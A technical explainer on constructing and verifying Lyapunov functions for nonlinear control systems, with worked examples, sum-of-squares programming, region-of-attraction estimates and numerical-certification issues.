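# Finding Lyapunov functions with sum-of-squares programs, Zubov's equation and neural networks

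## What a Lyapunov function proves and what must be fixed before looking for one

A Lyapunov function is a scalar function of a system's state that decreases along every trajectory of the system. Finding such a function proves, without solving the equations of motion, that the system settles into a target from every starting state in some region. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his 1892 doctoral thesis. It was little used until the 1950s, when engineers found that it could handle the strongly nonlinear guidance systems of aircraft and rockets. It has been a standard tool of control theory since.

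The conditions on a Lyapunov function, usually written V, are easy to state, but they don't show which V to try. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, surveyed the known constructions and found none that was both generally applicable and scalable. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good first guess. Otherwise people usually pick a family of functions with adjustable coefficients, such as polynomials or neural networks, and have a computer search it. A polynomial is a finite sum of terms, each a number times whole-number powers of the variables, such as 3x1^2 - x1 x2. A neural network passes its input through several layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinearity such as max(0, z). Training adjusts the matrices and offsets. Neural networks are also used as controllers. They often control well in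 practice but come with no guarantee, and much of the current interest in Lyapunov functions comes from wanting to supply one.

### States, policies and the closed loop

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines its future. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. The dynamics f give the rate of change of the state in continuous time, x' = f(x, u), or the next state in discrete time, next x = f(x, u), where u is the action. A policy, which control engineers more often call a controller, maps the observed state to an action, u = π(x). Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x' = f(x, π(x)), which runs without outside input.

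Lyapunov analysis concerns the closed loop. An engineer who retrains the policy, even slightly, changes the closed loop and has to check the old V again. From here on, f(x) means the closed-loop dynamics.

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is there. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to it. By convention, the coordinates put the equilibrium of interest at 0.

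Example A has one state variable, and its plant (the system before a controller is added) is x' = x^3 + u. With u = 0, the state diverges from every starting point except 0. The policy u = -x gives the closed loop x' = -x + x^3, which Tedrake (2024) also uses as a first example in *Underactuated Robotics*. The closed loop has equilibria at -1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.5 the velocity is -0.375, so the state moves toward 0; at x = 1.1 the velocity is +0.231, so the state moves away from 0. The region of attraction of 0 is the open interval (-1, 1).

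### The conditions and the argument behind them

Let D be a region around the equilibrium. V is a Lyapunov function on D if V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state in D, and V falls along trajectories. In continuous time this last requirement, the decrease condition, reads

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x in D except 0.

Here ∇V is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of V. By the chain rule, the product is the rate at which V changes as a trajectory passes through x, so it can be computed from V and f near x alone. In discrete time the condition is V(f(x)) - V(x) < 0. This condition doesn't involve the gradient, so *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) requires only that V be continuous.

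The energy of a damped pendulum shows why the inequality should be strict. Tedrake computes that this energy changes at the rate -b θ'^2, where b is the damping and θ' the angular velocity. The rate is zero for an instant whenever the pendulum stops at the top of a swing. The condition V' ≤ 0 alone proves that a state starting near the equilibrium stays near it, but not that it converges. To prove convergence, one can use LaSalle's theorem, which says that a bounded trajectory converges to the largest invariant set on which V' = 0. The pendulum can remain at zero speed only at an equilibrium, so that set contains only equilibria. A strictly negative V' makes this argument unnecessary.

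The conditions so far concern single states, but we can use sublevel sets to draw a conclusion about whole trajectories. A lemma in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Expert* (2010) states that if, for some number c, the set S of states with V ≤ c is bounded and lies inside D, then every trajectory that starts in S stays in S and converges to 0.

S is forward invariant, meaning that trajectories starting in S never leave it. To leave, a trajectory would have to pass through a state where V = c with V increasing. But every such state belongs to S, where V decreases along trajectories. Since S is also bounded, the state cannot grow without bound.

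Every trajectory in S converges to 0. V keeps decreasing and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. Suppose L were positive. The trajectory would then stay in the shell where L ≤ V ≤ c, which is closed and bounded and does not contain 0. The continuous function V' has a maximum on this shell, and that maximum is negative, say -γ. V would then lose at least γ per unit of time and be negative after time c/γ, which is impossible. Hence L = 0, and since V vanishes in S only at 0, the state tends to 0. All of S therefore lies in the region of attraction. Bof and colleagues give the same proof in discrete time, with the smallest one-step decrease in V in place of γ.

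A proof of convergence from every initial state also requires V to grow without limit in every direction. If V flattens out far from the origin, it can keep decreasing while the state escapes to infinity.

In example A, V = x^2/2 gives V' = x(-x + x^3) = -x^2 + x^4, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. Every level c below 1/2 satisfies the lemma, and together these sublevel sets fill (-1, 1), the whole region of attraction. A certificate rarely covers the whole region in higher dimensions.

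### Why decrease on a box is not enough

Training samples and verification software usually cover a box, the set of states whose coordinates all lie between fixed limits. Even if V passes every check on the box, some states in the box may lie outside the region of attraction.

Checking that V decreases along trajectories inside a box proves convergence only for states inside a closed contour of V that lies within the box. A trajectory can't cross such a contour outward, because V would have to increase. But it can leave the box while V is still decreasing, for example if V has a long, narrow valley running diagonally across the box and the trajectory starts on the valley's side near the box's edge. Nobody has checked V outside the box, so the trajectory may end up in another valley.

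The lecture slides *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction* contain a case where this goes wrong. The system is x1' = x2, x2' = -x1 + x1^3/3 - x2, and V = 1.5 x1^2 - x1^4/6 + x1 x2 + x2^2 has the derivative V' = -x1^2 (1 - x1^2/3) - x2^2. On the whole strip |x1| < √3 ≈ 1.73, V is positive and V' is negative, except at 0. A trajectory starting at (1.7, 3) initially moves right at speed 3 and leaves the strip almost at once, with V decreasing as it does. It never returns, because x1 keeps growing while x2 is positive, and x2 cannot drop through zero when x1 > √3, since its rate of change wherever x2 = 0 is x1 (x1^2/3 - 1) > 0.

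The remedy is to choose c below the smallest value of V on the edge of D. In discrete time this is not enough, because a state can jump over the edge without landing on it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, surround the box with a ring wide enough that any state that leaves the box in one step lands in the ring. They then choose c below the minimum of V over the ring. A state in the box with V < c cannot land in the ring, because V would have to increase.

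V may also fall below c again far from the origin. *SCORE* (2026), a statistical method for estimating regions of attraction, therefore uses only the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the origin. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) instead intersects the sublevel set with the domain.

### What to fix before the search

The model f must be fixed first, because the proof applies only to that f. Replacing continuous time with discrete steps changes the system. For example, simulating example A with Euler steps of length 2.5 gives next x = -1.5x + 2.5x^3, for which 0 repels nearby states. Uncertain coefficients shrink the region that the proof covers. Tedrake considers x' = -x + αx^3 with α anywhere between 3/4 and 3/2. The same V = x^2/2 works for all these systems, but only for |x| < √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

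The target must be an exact equilibrium of the closed loop. Suppose the closed loop of example A has a small constant error, x' = -x + x^3 + 0.1. The equilibrium at 0 then moves to about x = 0.101. At that point f = 0, so V' = 0 for every differentiable V, and no function with its minimum at 0 can satisfy the decrease condition on a region containing both points. Trained policies are prone to this problem. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) gives an example in which every learned closed loop settles at a positive distance from the target, so the theorems about convergence to the target do not apply. To prove convergence, one must first solve f(x) = 0 for the actual closed loop and move the origin there, or change the policy so that the target is an equilibrium.

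A domain can be too large as well as too small. On the interval |x| ≤ 1.2, example A has the extra equilibria -1 and 1, so no candidate can satisfy the decrease condition on the whole interval, even if it works near 0. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) criticizes earlier neural methods for imposing that condition on an entire box chosen in advance when only the region of attraction mattered.

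The last thing to settle is what to claim about stability. Convergence to the exact equilibrium is the most demanding claim, because V' shrinks to zero near the origin and leaves no margin for a numerical check there. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses an analytic bound in a small neighborhood of the origin and a solver on the rest of the domain. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead exclude the neighborhood from verification, and they note that checking only the remaining region can establish only practical stability, meaning convergence to a small set around the equilibrium.

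For many purposes that is enough. If V falls at every state between two levels c1 < c2, trajectories that start below c2 end up in the set V ≤ c1 and stay there. This set can be very small. A code example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) checks that V(next state) - V(state) + 0.1 V(state) stays below 0.000001. The tolerance allows V to rise at states very close to the origin, but V must fall wherever it exceeds 0.00001, so a trajectory that remains in the checked region converges to the set below that value. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a decrease condition with an added term for model error and outside disturbances. Under this condition, the state converges to a neighborhood of the equilibrium whose size depends on how large the disturbance can be.

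The weakest useful claim is that the state stays inside a set, and proving it doesn't require knowing an equilibrium. For x' = -x + x^3 + α with α anywhere between -1/4 and 1/4, Tedrake checks V = x^2/2 only on the boundary V = 1/3. There V' is at most -2/9 + 0.204, which is negative, so no trajectory crosses outward, wherever the equilibrium is. The smaller set V ≤ 1/32 fails the same test, so a subset of an invariant set need not be invariant. Functions used only to prove that trajectories stay out of a forbidden region are called barrier functions. Such a proof could show, for example, that a drone does not flip over, without showing whether it ever hovers exactly level.

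### The cheapest method, worked on a second example

Example B is the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time:

x1' = -x2, x2' = x1 - (1 - x1^2) x2.

In forward time, the oscillator settles into a single repeating cycle from every initial state except the origin. Reversing time makes the cycle repelling and the origin attracting. States inside the cycle then converge to the origin and states outside it diverge, so the region of attraction is exactly the cycle's interior. The cycle has no simple formula, but it is easy to trace by simulation, which makes the system a convenient test for any certificate.

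The cheapest way to get a V is to linearize. Near 0 the term x1^2 x2 is negligible, and dropping it leaves x' = Ax, where A has rows (0, -1) and (1, -1). Its eigenvalues are -0.5 ± 0.87i. The negative real parts mean that the linear system spirals into 0. For a linear system one tries V = x^T P x with a symmetric matrix P, which gives V' = x^T (A^T P + P A) x. Requiring V' = -(x1^2 + x2^2) yields the Lyapunov equation,

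A^T P + P A = -I,

where I is the identity matrix. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces the underlying theorem to Lyapunov's own monograph: the equation has a solution with x^T P x positive away from 0 exactly when the linear system is asymptotically stable. (In discrete time the equation is A^T P A - P = -I, and the eigenvalues must have absolute value below 1.) For example B it amounts to three linear equations in the entries of P:

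2 p12 = -1
p22 - p11 - p12 = 0
-2 p12 - 2 p22 = -1

They give p12 = -0.5, p22 = 1 and p11 = 1.5, so V = 1.5 x1^2 - x1 x2 + x2^2.

This V is a candidate for the full system too, but V' now includes the part that the linearization dropped:

V' = -(x1^2 + x2^2) - x1^3 x2 + 2 x1^2 x2^2.

The quadratic part wins near 0 and the quartic part wins far out. The remaining question is how large c can be.

We can answer this by hand with a norm bound. With r^2 = x1^2 + x2^2, the quartic part factors as -x1 · (x1 x2) · (x1 - 2 x2). The three factors are at most r, r^2/2 and √5 r in absolute value, so V' ≤ -r^2 + (√5/2) r^4, which is negative for 0 < r^2 < 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. The proof needs a sublevel set of V inside the disc r^2 < 2/√5. The smaller eigenvalue of P is 0.691, so V ≥ 0.691 r^2, and every state with V < 0.691 × 0.894 = 0.618 lies in the disc. The set V < 0.618 is therefore in the region of attraction.

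The bound is wasteful because the three factors never reach their maxima in the same direction. *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction* bounds the product more tightly in polar coordinates and gets 0.803. The best possible level for this V comes from finding where V' vanishes and taking the smallest V there. On the line x2 = t x1,

V' = -x1^2 (1 + t^2) + x1^4 t(2t - 1).

For t between 0 and 1/2 this never reaches zero away from the origin, and neither does V' on the axis x1 = 0, where it equals -x2^2. For every other t it is negative until x1^2 = (1 + t^2) / (t(2t - 1)), and at that point

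V = (1.5 - t + t^2)(1 + t^2) / (t(2t - 1)).

Minimizing over the single variable t gives a local minimum of 2.42 near t = 1.40 and a lower one of 2.304 near t = -0.88. So V falls throughout the set V < 2.30 except at 0. The smallest ellipse that touches the curve V' = 0 is V = 2.304, which touches it at about (0.86, -0.75) and the opposite point. An article in IEEE Control Systems Magazine reports a level of 2.3 for the same V from a numerical optimization.

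The area of the ellipse is proportional to c, so the exact calculation certifies 3.7 times the area of the norm bound with the same V. The ellipse still misses part of the region of attraction because V is quadratic. It reaches x1 = ±1.36, while the cycle reaches about ±2. Other positive definite matrices on the right side of the Lyapunov equation tilt and stretch the ellipse, but each choice the magazine plots does better in some direction and worse in others. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) shows the same loss on a trained controller. The paper computes the largest valid quadratic sublevel set ray by ray, much as above. For one controller, the set contains 88.4% of randomly drawn starts, though only 0.52% of starts diverge in simulation.

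With two state variables, the minimization runs over a single number t, and a plot shows that there is no lower minimum. With ten, it runs over a nine-dimensional set of directions. If the search misses the true minimum, it returns a c that is too large, so the certificate is false.

### Existence without construction

A better V than the quadratic one exists for example B. According to Kellett, mathematicians had largely settled by the end of the 1950s which kinds of stability guarantee a Lyapunov function for ordinary differential equations. An asymptotically stable equilibrium always has one, and in principle the solution of a partial differential equation gives the exact region of attraction.

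The existence proofs do not make the function easy to find, though. Bof and colleagues prove existence in discrete time for systems that converge exponentially fast. They define V(x) as the sum of the squared distances from 0 over the next N states of the trajectory starting at x, similar to the value function in reinforcement learning. One step along the trajectory removes the first term of the sum and adds a new last one, which is much smaller if N is large, so V falls. But evaluating V requires computing the trajectory from every x, which a Lyapunov function is meant to avoid.

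## Searching for a polynomial Lyapunov function with sum-of-squares programming

To find V without computing trajectories, one can let V be a polynomial with unknown coefficients and solve for them. If the dynamics f are also polynomial, then V' = ∇V · f is a polynomial, and the Lyapunov conditions require V and −V' to be positive everywhere except at 0.

For a quadratic polynomial x^T P x, we can check nonnegativity from the eigenvalues of P. From degree 4 on, checking it is NP-hard, as Hall (2019) notes in *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials*, so every known algorithm becomes impractically slow on some inputs as the number of variables grows. Parrilo (2000), in *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization*, therefore used a stronger condition that a computer can test. It requires the polynomial to be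 a sum of squares (SOS) of other polynomials, which guarantees that it is never negative.

### Turning the test into a matrix problem

A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = z^T Q z for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, meaning a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Here z is the vector of monomials, such as x1^2 or x1 x2, of degree up to half that of p. Any symmetric Q that satisfies this equation is called a Gram matrix of p, and if it is positive semidefinite, diagonalizing it gives the squares.

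Parrilo's example is p = 2x1^4 + 2x1^3 x2 - x1^2 x2^2 + 5x2^4, with z = (x1^2, x2^2, x1 x2). The product of the first two entries of z equals the square of the third, so different matrices can give the same p. Here they are the matrices with rows

(2, -λ, 1), (-λ, 5, 0), (1, 0, 2λ - 1)

for any number λ. With λ = 0 there is a -1 on the diagonal and the matrix proves nothing. With λ = 3 it is positive semidefinite, and

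p = 1/2 (2x1^2 - 3x2^2 + x1 x2)^2 + 1/2 (x2^2 + 3x1 x2)^2.

Finding a suitable λ means solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over positive semidefinite matrices whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. Such problems are convex, so any local optimum is also global. According to *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013), progress in solving them revived Lyapunov theory as a computational tool.

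Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, and the test misses them. Hilbert showed in 1888 that the two properties coincide only for polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables, as Parrilo and Lall (2003) summarize in *Sum of Squares*. The standard counterexample is Motzkin's polynomial, x^4 y^2 + x^2 y^4 + 1 - 3x^2 y^2. It is never negative, because the average of the first three terms is at least their geometric mean, x^2 y^2. If it were a sum of squares, the squared polynomials could contain only the monomials x^2 y, xy^2, xy and 1, since any other monomial would produce powers that don't occur. Of the products of these monomials, only the square of xy gives x^2 y^2, so the coefficient of x^2 y^2 would be a sum of squared numbers, which cannot equal -3.

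Adding a constant doesn't change that coefficient, so Motzkin's polynomial would still fail the test. But Parrilo shows that multiplying Motzkin's polynomial by x^2 + y^2 + 1 gives a sum of squares, which proves that Motzkin's polynomial is nonnegative.

### Searching for V

The coefficients of V enter V' linearly, so they can be unknowns in the same semidefinite program. The program looks for a V such that both V and -V' are sums of squares. For the system

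x1' = -x1 - 2x2^2, x2' = -x2 - x1 x2 - 2x2^3,

Parrilo searched the polynomials of degree up to 4 and simplified the result to V = x1^2 + 2x2^2. Its derivative along trajectories is V' = -4x2^2 - 2(x1 + 2x2^2)^2, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Since V also grows without bound in every direction, every trajectory converges to 0.

V = 0 also satisfies the two conditions, and a solver may return it. Hall reports this result for a jet engine model, x' = -y - 3x^2/2 - x^3/2, y' = 3x - y. The solver returned V = 0 when V had degree 2 and found a valid V at degree 4. *On the Construction of Lyapunov Functions using the Sum of Squares Decomposition* (Papachristodoulou and Prajna, 2002) rules out the zero solution by requiring V - W to be a sum of squares, where W is a positive function such as 0.1(x1^2 + x2^2). With this W, V also grows without limit as the state moves away from the origin,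 which a proof of global convergence requires.

Their first example has six states and cubic dynamics. No quadratic V turned up. At degree 4 the search ran over all 203 monomials of degree 2 to 4, and the software returned

V = 0.7257x1^2 + 1.3x2^4 + 2.325x3^2 + 1.575x4^2 + 0.65x5^4 + 1.3x6^2.

Only six of the 203 monomials appear in the V that the search found, but nobody knew in advance which six. Papachristodoulou and Prajna also point out that a failed search does not show that the equilibrium is unstable, because a V of higher degree may exist.

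The dynamics don't have to be polynomial from the start. For a pendulum attached to a spinning arm, Papachristodoulou and Prajna replace the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle with two new variables, u1 and u2, constrained by u1^2 + u2^2 = 1. The hanging position is stable as long as the squared speed of the arm is below 10 in their units. They found a V, with the speed as a parameter, that has its minimum at the hanging position whenever the squared speed is below 9.9979.

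### Proving decrease only below a level

Most closed loops are stable only in some region, so -V' isn't positive everywhere and the global program has no solution. The local version adds an unknown SOS polynomial s, called a multiplier, and requires that

-V' - s(c - V) be a sum of squares.

Where V ≤ c, we have -V' ≥ s(c - V) ≥ 0, so V' ≤ 0 on the whole sublevel set. Outside it, c - V is negative, so the condition allows V to rise.

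Take example A, x' = -x + x^3, with V = x^2. Then -V' = 2x^2 - 2x^4. The multiplier must vanish at 0, because there the expression equals -c s(0). The simplest choice is s = a x^2, which gives

-V' - s(c - V) = (2 - ac)x^2 + (a - 2)x^4.

This is a sum of squares exactly when a ≥ 2 and ac ≤ 2, so a = 2 allows the largest c, which is 1. With s = 2x^2 the expression becomes 2x^2(1 - c). For every c below 1 it is positive away from 0, so V strictly decreases on the set x^2 ≤ c except at 0. As before, these sets together fill the region of attraction. At c = 1 the expression is zero, and V does not strictly decrease on the whole set because -1 and 1 are equilibria.

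For example B, the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, linearization gave V = 1.5x1^2 - x1 x2 + x2^2, and a minimization over one variable showed that it works up to c = 2.304. We can now prove c = 2.3 without a minimization. Take s = (x1^2 + x2^2)/2.3. Multiplied by 2.3, the expression becomes

1.5x1^4 + 1.3x1^3 x2 - 2.1x1^2 x2^2 - x1 x2^3 + x2^4,

which equals z^T Q z for z = (x1^2, x1 x2, x2^2) and Q with rows

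(1.5, 0.65, -1.2), (0.65, 0.3, -0.5), (-1.2, -0.5, 1).

A few multiplications show that the determinants of the upper left blocks of Q are 1.5, 0.0275 and 0.0005. All three are positive, so Q has only positive eigenvalues, and V falls everywhere in the set V ≤ 2.3 except at 0.

In higher dimensions, a minimization can return a false certificate, whereas an SOS program of too low a degree only returns a c that is valid but smaller than necessary.

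Since c multiplies the unknown polynomial s, the best c for a fixed V is usually found by bisection, which requires solving a series of programs. Parrilo instead looks for the largest γ such that (V - γ)(x^2 + y^2) + pV' is a sum of squares for some polynomial p. Then V ≥ γ wherever V' = 0, except at the origin. Because γ multiplies only a known polynomial, a single program can find its largest value. For the system x' = -x + y, y' = 0.1x - 2y - x^2 - 0.1x^3 with V = x^2 + y^2, an earlier method had certified a disc of radius 1.911. Parrilo's program certified radius 2.667, the largest possible for this V, because V' vanishes at a point on that circle.

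### Searching for V and the multiplier together

If V is also unknown, the local condition contains the product sV of two unknown polynomials. This product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either polynomial when the other is fixed, but not in both together. A semidefinite program doesn't allow such products, and the set of valid pairs (s, V) need not be convex.

The usual way around this is to alternate between the multiplier and V. The search starts from a V that works near the equilibrium, such as the quadratic one from the Lyapunov equation. The first step holds V fixed and finds the multiplier with the largest c. The second holds the multiplier fixed and looks for a V that covers a larger region, and then the two steps repeat. The previous answer remains available at each step, so in exact arithmetic the objective never gets worse, but it can stop improving too early. Cunis and Legat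 (2022), in *Sequential sum-of-squares programming for analysis of nonlinear systems*, note that convergence is guaranteed only in special cases.

Cunis and Legat update both polynomials at once. Around the current pair (V0, s0), they replace the product sV with s0 V + V0 s - s0 V0, which is linear in the unknowns. Solving the resulting convex program gives a direction, and a line search sets the step length. The approximation ignores the term (s - s0)(V - V0), so an intermediate pair may violate the true conditions. They prove that the method converges if it starts close enough to a solution that meets certain regularity conditions.

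*On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (Olucak and Cunis, February 2026) added curvature information and a rule for accepting steps. The rule accepts a step only if, compared with each earlier result in a stored list, it improves either the objective or the constraint violation. If no step qualifies, the algorithm temporarily works only on reducing the violation.

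One of Olucak and Cunis's tests used a seven-state model of an F/A-18 fighter under closed-loop control, taken from an earlier analysis of how susceptible the aircraft's controllers are to the falling-leaf mode, a type of loss of control. The objective measured how far V was from a polynomial describing a prescribed safe set, so lower was better. The sequential method converged in 19 iterations and 52.5 seconds, with a final value of 2.42. Alternation had not converged after 100 iterations and 277 seconds, and its value was still 4557. Both methods started from the linearized V, which was infeasible for alternation at the prescribed level, so Olucak and Cunis had to use bisection for alternation's first step.

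The difference was smaller on a planar robot arm. From a good starting point, both methods reached nearly the same objective for every size of arm. With 24 states, the sequential method took 97 minutes and alternation took about ten hours. From a deliberately bad starting point, alternation couldn't begin, while the sequential method found at least a feasible solution for every arm. These certificates apply to quadratic approximations of the arm's dynamics, and the reported number of constraints is consistent with a quadratic V. The results don't show that a V of degree 6 could be computed for 24 states.

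Searching for a controller at the same time as V adds more products of unknowns. On a six-state model of a space telescope, alternation failed after six iterations, while the sequential method found a controller and a V in 74 seconds.

### What a higher degree gains

The best ellipse for example B with the linearized V has an area of about 6.5. To see what degree 4 adds, we can choose quartic terms that cancel the quartic part of V'. This takes five linear equations, and the result is

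V = 1.5x1^2 - x1 x2 + x2^2 + (x1^4 + 16x1^2 x2^2 - 8x1 x2^3 + 2x2^4)/28,

V' = -(x1^2 + x2^2) + (2/7) x1^2 x2^2 (4x1^2 - 3x1 x2 + x2^2).

Minimizing V over the curve V' = 0, one direction at a time as before, gives a level of 3.768. The sublevel set has an area of about 8.5, 31% more than the ellipse. It reaches x1 = ±1.59, compared with ±1.36 for the ellipse and about ±2 for the cycle. An optimal quartic V would cover at least as much.

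All these sets are inner approximations, meaning that every state in them converges. In *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems*, Henrion and Korda (2013) compute outer approximations, which contain every state that can reach a small target set at a final time T without leaving a given bounded set X. Their program searches for a polynomial v(t, x) that never increases along trajectories in X and is at least zero on the target at time T. Every state x that can reach the target this way therefore satisfies v(0, x) ≥ 0. The program makes the set of states satisfying this inequality small by minimizing the integral of another polynomial that is at least v(0, x) + 1 and never negative.

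Here the inequalities must hold on the known set X rather than on an unknown sublevel set of V, so they contain no products of unknowns. Each degree requires solving one convex program, and Henrion and Korda prove that the excess volume tends to zero as the degree grows.

| System | Excess volume of the outer approximation, by degree |
|---|---|
| Example A, rescaled and slowed down | 31.6% (4), 3.3% (8), 0.9% (16), 1.5% (32) |
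| A reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 49.3% (10), 19.7% (12), 11.1% (14), 5.7% (16) |

The oscillator has a stronger nonlinear term than example B. The slight rise in volume at degree 32 is possible because only the integral is guaranteed to fall.

An outer approximation proves that every state outside it fails, but it cannot certify a controller because some of the states inside it fail too. The gap between it and an inner approximation shows how much a better V could still enlarge the inner one.

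### Checking a function found by other means

Fixing V removes the product of unknowns, so SOS programming can check a V that came from another method, including one that gives no guarantee. *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction* (Bierwart and Mauroy, 2026) builds V from eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator, which are functions φ that satisfy ∇φ · f = λφ. Along a trajectory, such a φ is multiplied by e^(λt), so |φ|^2 decays whenever λ has a negative real part. Near a stable equilibrium there are usually as many of these functions as states, and the sum of their squared magnitudes is a Lyapunov function.

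A computer can only approximate the eigenfunctions, for example by polynomials up to some degree, so the sum V is only a candidate Lyapunov function. Bierwart and Mauroy search for two levels γ1 < γ2 such that V decreases along trajectories wherever its value is between them. They use bisection to search for the levels and an SOS program to find the multipliers. This proves convergence to the equilibrium only if γ1 is zero.

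For dynamics that aren't polynomial, Bierwart and Mauroy use a polynomial approximation and add its error to V' with the worst possible sign. In one example with a square root in the dynamics, an approximation that was accurate over the whole region had a constant error, which was larger in magnitude than V' close to the equilibrium. A Taylor approximation was accurate only close to the equilibrium. The two resulting functions together proved convergence, the first by showing that the state enters a small set and the second by showing that it then converges to 0. The proof is valid only if the error bounds are correct, and for another example they obtained the Taylor bounds by inspection.

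The runs took between five seconds and two minutes on a laptop, but verification was limited to systems with at most three states. For systems with up to 14 states, candidate Lyapunov functions could be computed but only tested on random samples. The choice of multiplier degree strongly affected the outcome, even for small systems.

### How fast the problem grows

A polynomial of degree 2d in n variables needs a Gram matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to d. The number of rows is the binomial coefficient C(n+d, d), so a polynomial of degree 6 needs 84 rows for 6 states and 455 for 12. The decrease condition usually needs a larger matrix. If f is cubic and V has degree 6, V' can have degree 8, which requires 210 rows for 6 states and 1,820 for 12.

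The program must also match all C(n+2d, 2d) coefficients of the polynomial. For a polynomial of degree 8 in 12 variables, that means 125,970 equations. Standard interior-point solvers form a matrix with one row and one column per equation, which here would take about 127 gigabytes.

A faster test requires Q to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is always positive semidefinite, and a linear program can search for it. This is the DSOS test of Ahmadi and Majumdar. Their SDSOS test allows the entries of z to be rescaled first, which requires a second-order cone program, a type of problem that takes more computation than a linear program but less than a semidefinite program. Both tests accept fewer polynomials than the sum-of-squares test.

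Example B shows how much this can cost. The largest levels for the quadratic V with the multiplier (x1^2 + x2^2)/c are:

| Requirement on Q | Type of program | Largest c |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonally dominant (DSOS) | linear | 1.40 |
| Diagonally dominant after rescaling (SDSOS) | second-order cone | 1.63 |
| Positive semidefinite (SOS) | semidefinite | 2.304 |

DSOS certifies 61% of the area that the full test does, and SDSOS certifies 71%. Solving a sequence of these programs, each with a basis adapted to the previous solution, can recover part of the lost area.

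Sparsity, meaning that most possible monomials don't occur, can reduce the size without this loss. Parrilo uses a theorem to remove from z the monomials that can't appear in the squares. The argument is of the same kind as the one for Motzkin's polynomial above. Excluding terms from V itself, such as those that couple distant parts of a network, also makes the program smaller but may rule out every valid V.

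### When the solver is almost right

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the Q they return reproduces the polynomial only approximately and may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. A solver may even report success when the exact problem has no solution, so its answer is not a proof.

This error can be corrected by adjusting Q, provided that its smallest eigenvalue is large enough. Suppose that Q has N rows and each coefficient of z^T Q z differs from the polynomial's by at most δ. Spreading the differences over the entries of Q makes the identity exact and changes no eigenvalue by more than Nδ. If the smallest eigenvalue was larger than Nδ, the corrected matrix is still positive definite. With 84 rows and δ = 10^-8, a smallest eigenvalue of 10^-6 is enough. Doing the correction in rational numbers removes floating-point error from the proof.

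This is why the certificate for example B used c = 2.3 instead of 2.304. At the largest level, Q has a zero eigenvalue, and any rounding may make it negative. At 2.3 the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.004, which is large enough to allow rounding the entries to two decimals. Using the smaller level reduces the area by 0.2%.

A positive margin in the conditions serves the same purpose. The W of Papachristodoulou and Prajna is one such margin. Another is a small positive polynomial subtracted from -V', which Olucak and Cunis use in the decrease condition. The margin must vanish at the equilibrium because V and V' do. For the same reason, z should not contain the constant monomial 1. If it does, every valid Q has a zero on the diagonal and therefore a zero eigenvalue, which leaves no room for rounding.

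Hall observes that interior-point solvers tend to return solutions strictly inside the feasible set even without an explicit margin, but recommends checking the eigenvalues of the Gram matrices afterwards.

### A stable system without a polynomial Lyapunov function

A higher degree doesn't always help. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a two-state system whose origin attracts every trajectory, although no polynomial of any degree is a global Lyapunov function for it. Hall's review presents the example:

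x' = -x + xy, y' = -y.

A Lyapunov function that does work is V = ln(1 + x^2) + y^2. To verify it, write q = x^2/(1 + x^2), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

V' = -2q + 2qy - 2y^2 = -2[(y - q/2)^2 + q(1 - q/4)].

The bracket is positive everywhere except at the origin, the only point where q and y are both zero. V also grows without limit in every direction, so every trajectory converges.

Polynomials fail because x can become enormous before it decays. The solution is y = y0 e^(-t) and x = x0 exp(-t + y0(1 - e^(-t))). From (1, 10), for instance, x first climbs to about 810. Now start at (k, αk) with k > 1 and α > 0. At time ln k the state is (e^(α(k-1)), α). A Lyapunov function must have fallen on the way, so

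V(e^(α(k-1)), α) < V(k, αk).

If V is a polynomial, the right side grows at most like a power of k, while the left side grows exponentially if V(x, α) depends on x. This holds for some α > 0, since otherwise V would not depend on x and would be zero along the x-axis. The inequality therefore fails for large k. The logarithm avoids the problem because it turns exponential growth in x into linear growth in k.

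The argument relies on starting points arbitrarily far from the origin, so a polynomial may still work on a bounded region. Here the simple choice V = x^2 + y^2 does. Its derivative is V' = -2x^2(1 - y) - 2y^2, and away from the origin this vanishes only where V is at least 6.75. V therefore certifies a disc of radius almost 2.6 around the origin.

Peet and Papachristodoulou (2012), in *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound*, proved that an SOS polynomial Lyapunov function V exists whenever f is polynomial and every trajectory starting in a bounded region decays exponentially, meaning that |x(t)| ≤ K |x(0)| e^(-λt) for some K ≥ 1 and λ > 0. On that region, V lies between two positive multiples of |x|^2, and its derivative along trajectories is at most a negative multiple of |x|^2. The proof integrates |x(t)|^2 along the trajectory over a finite time, with the trajectory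 replaced by a polynomial approximation. This integral is SOS because integrating squared polynomials gives a sum of squares.

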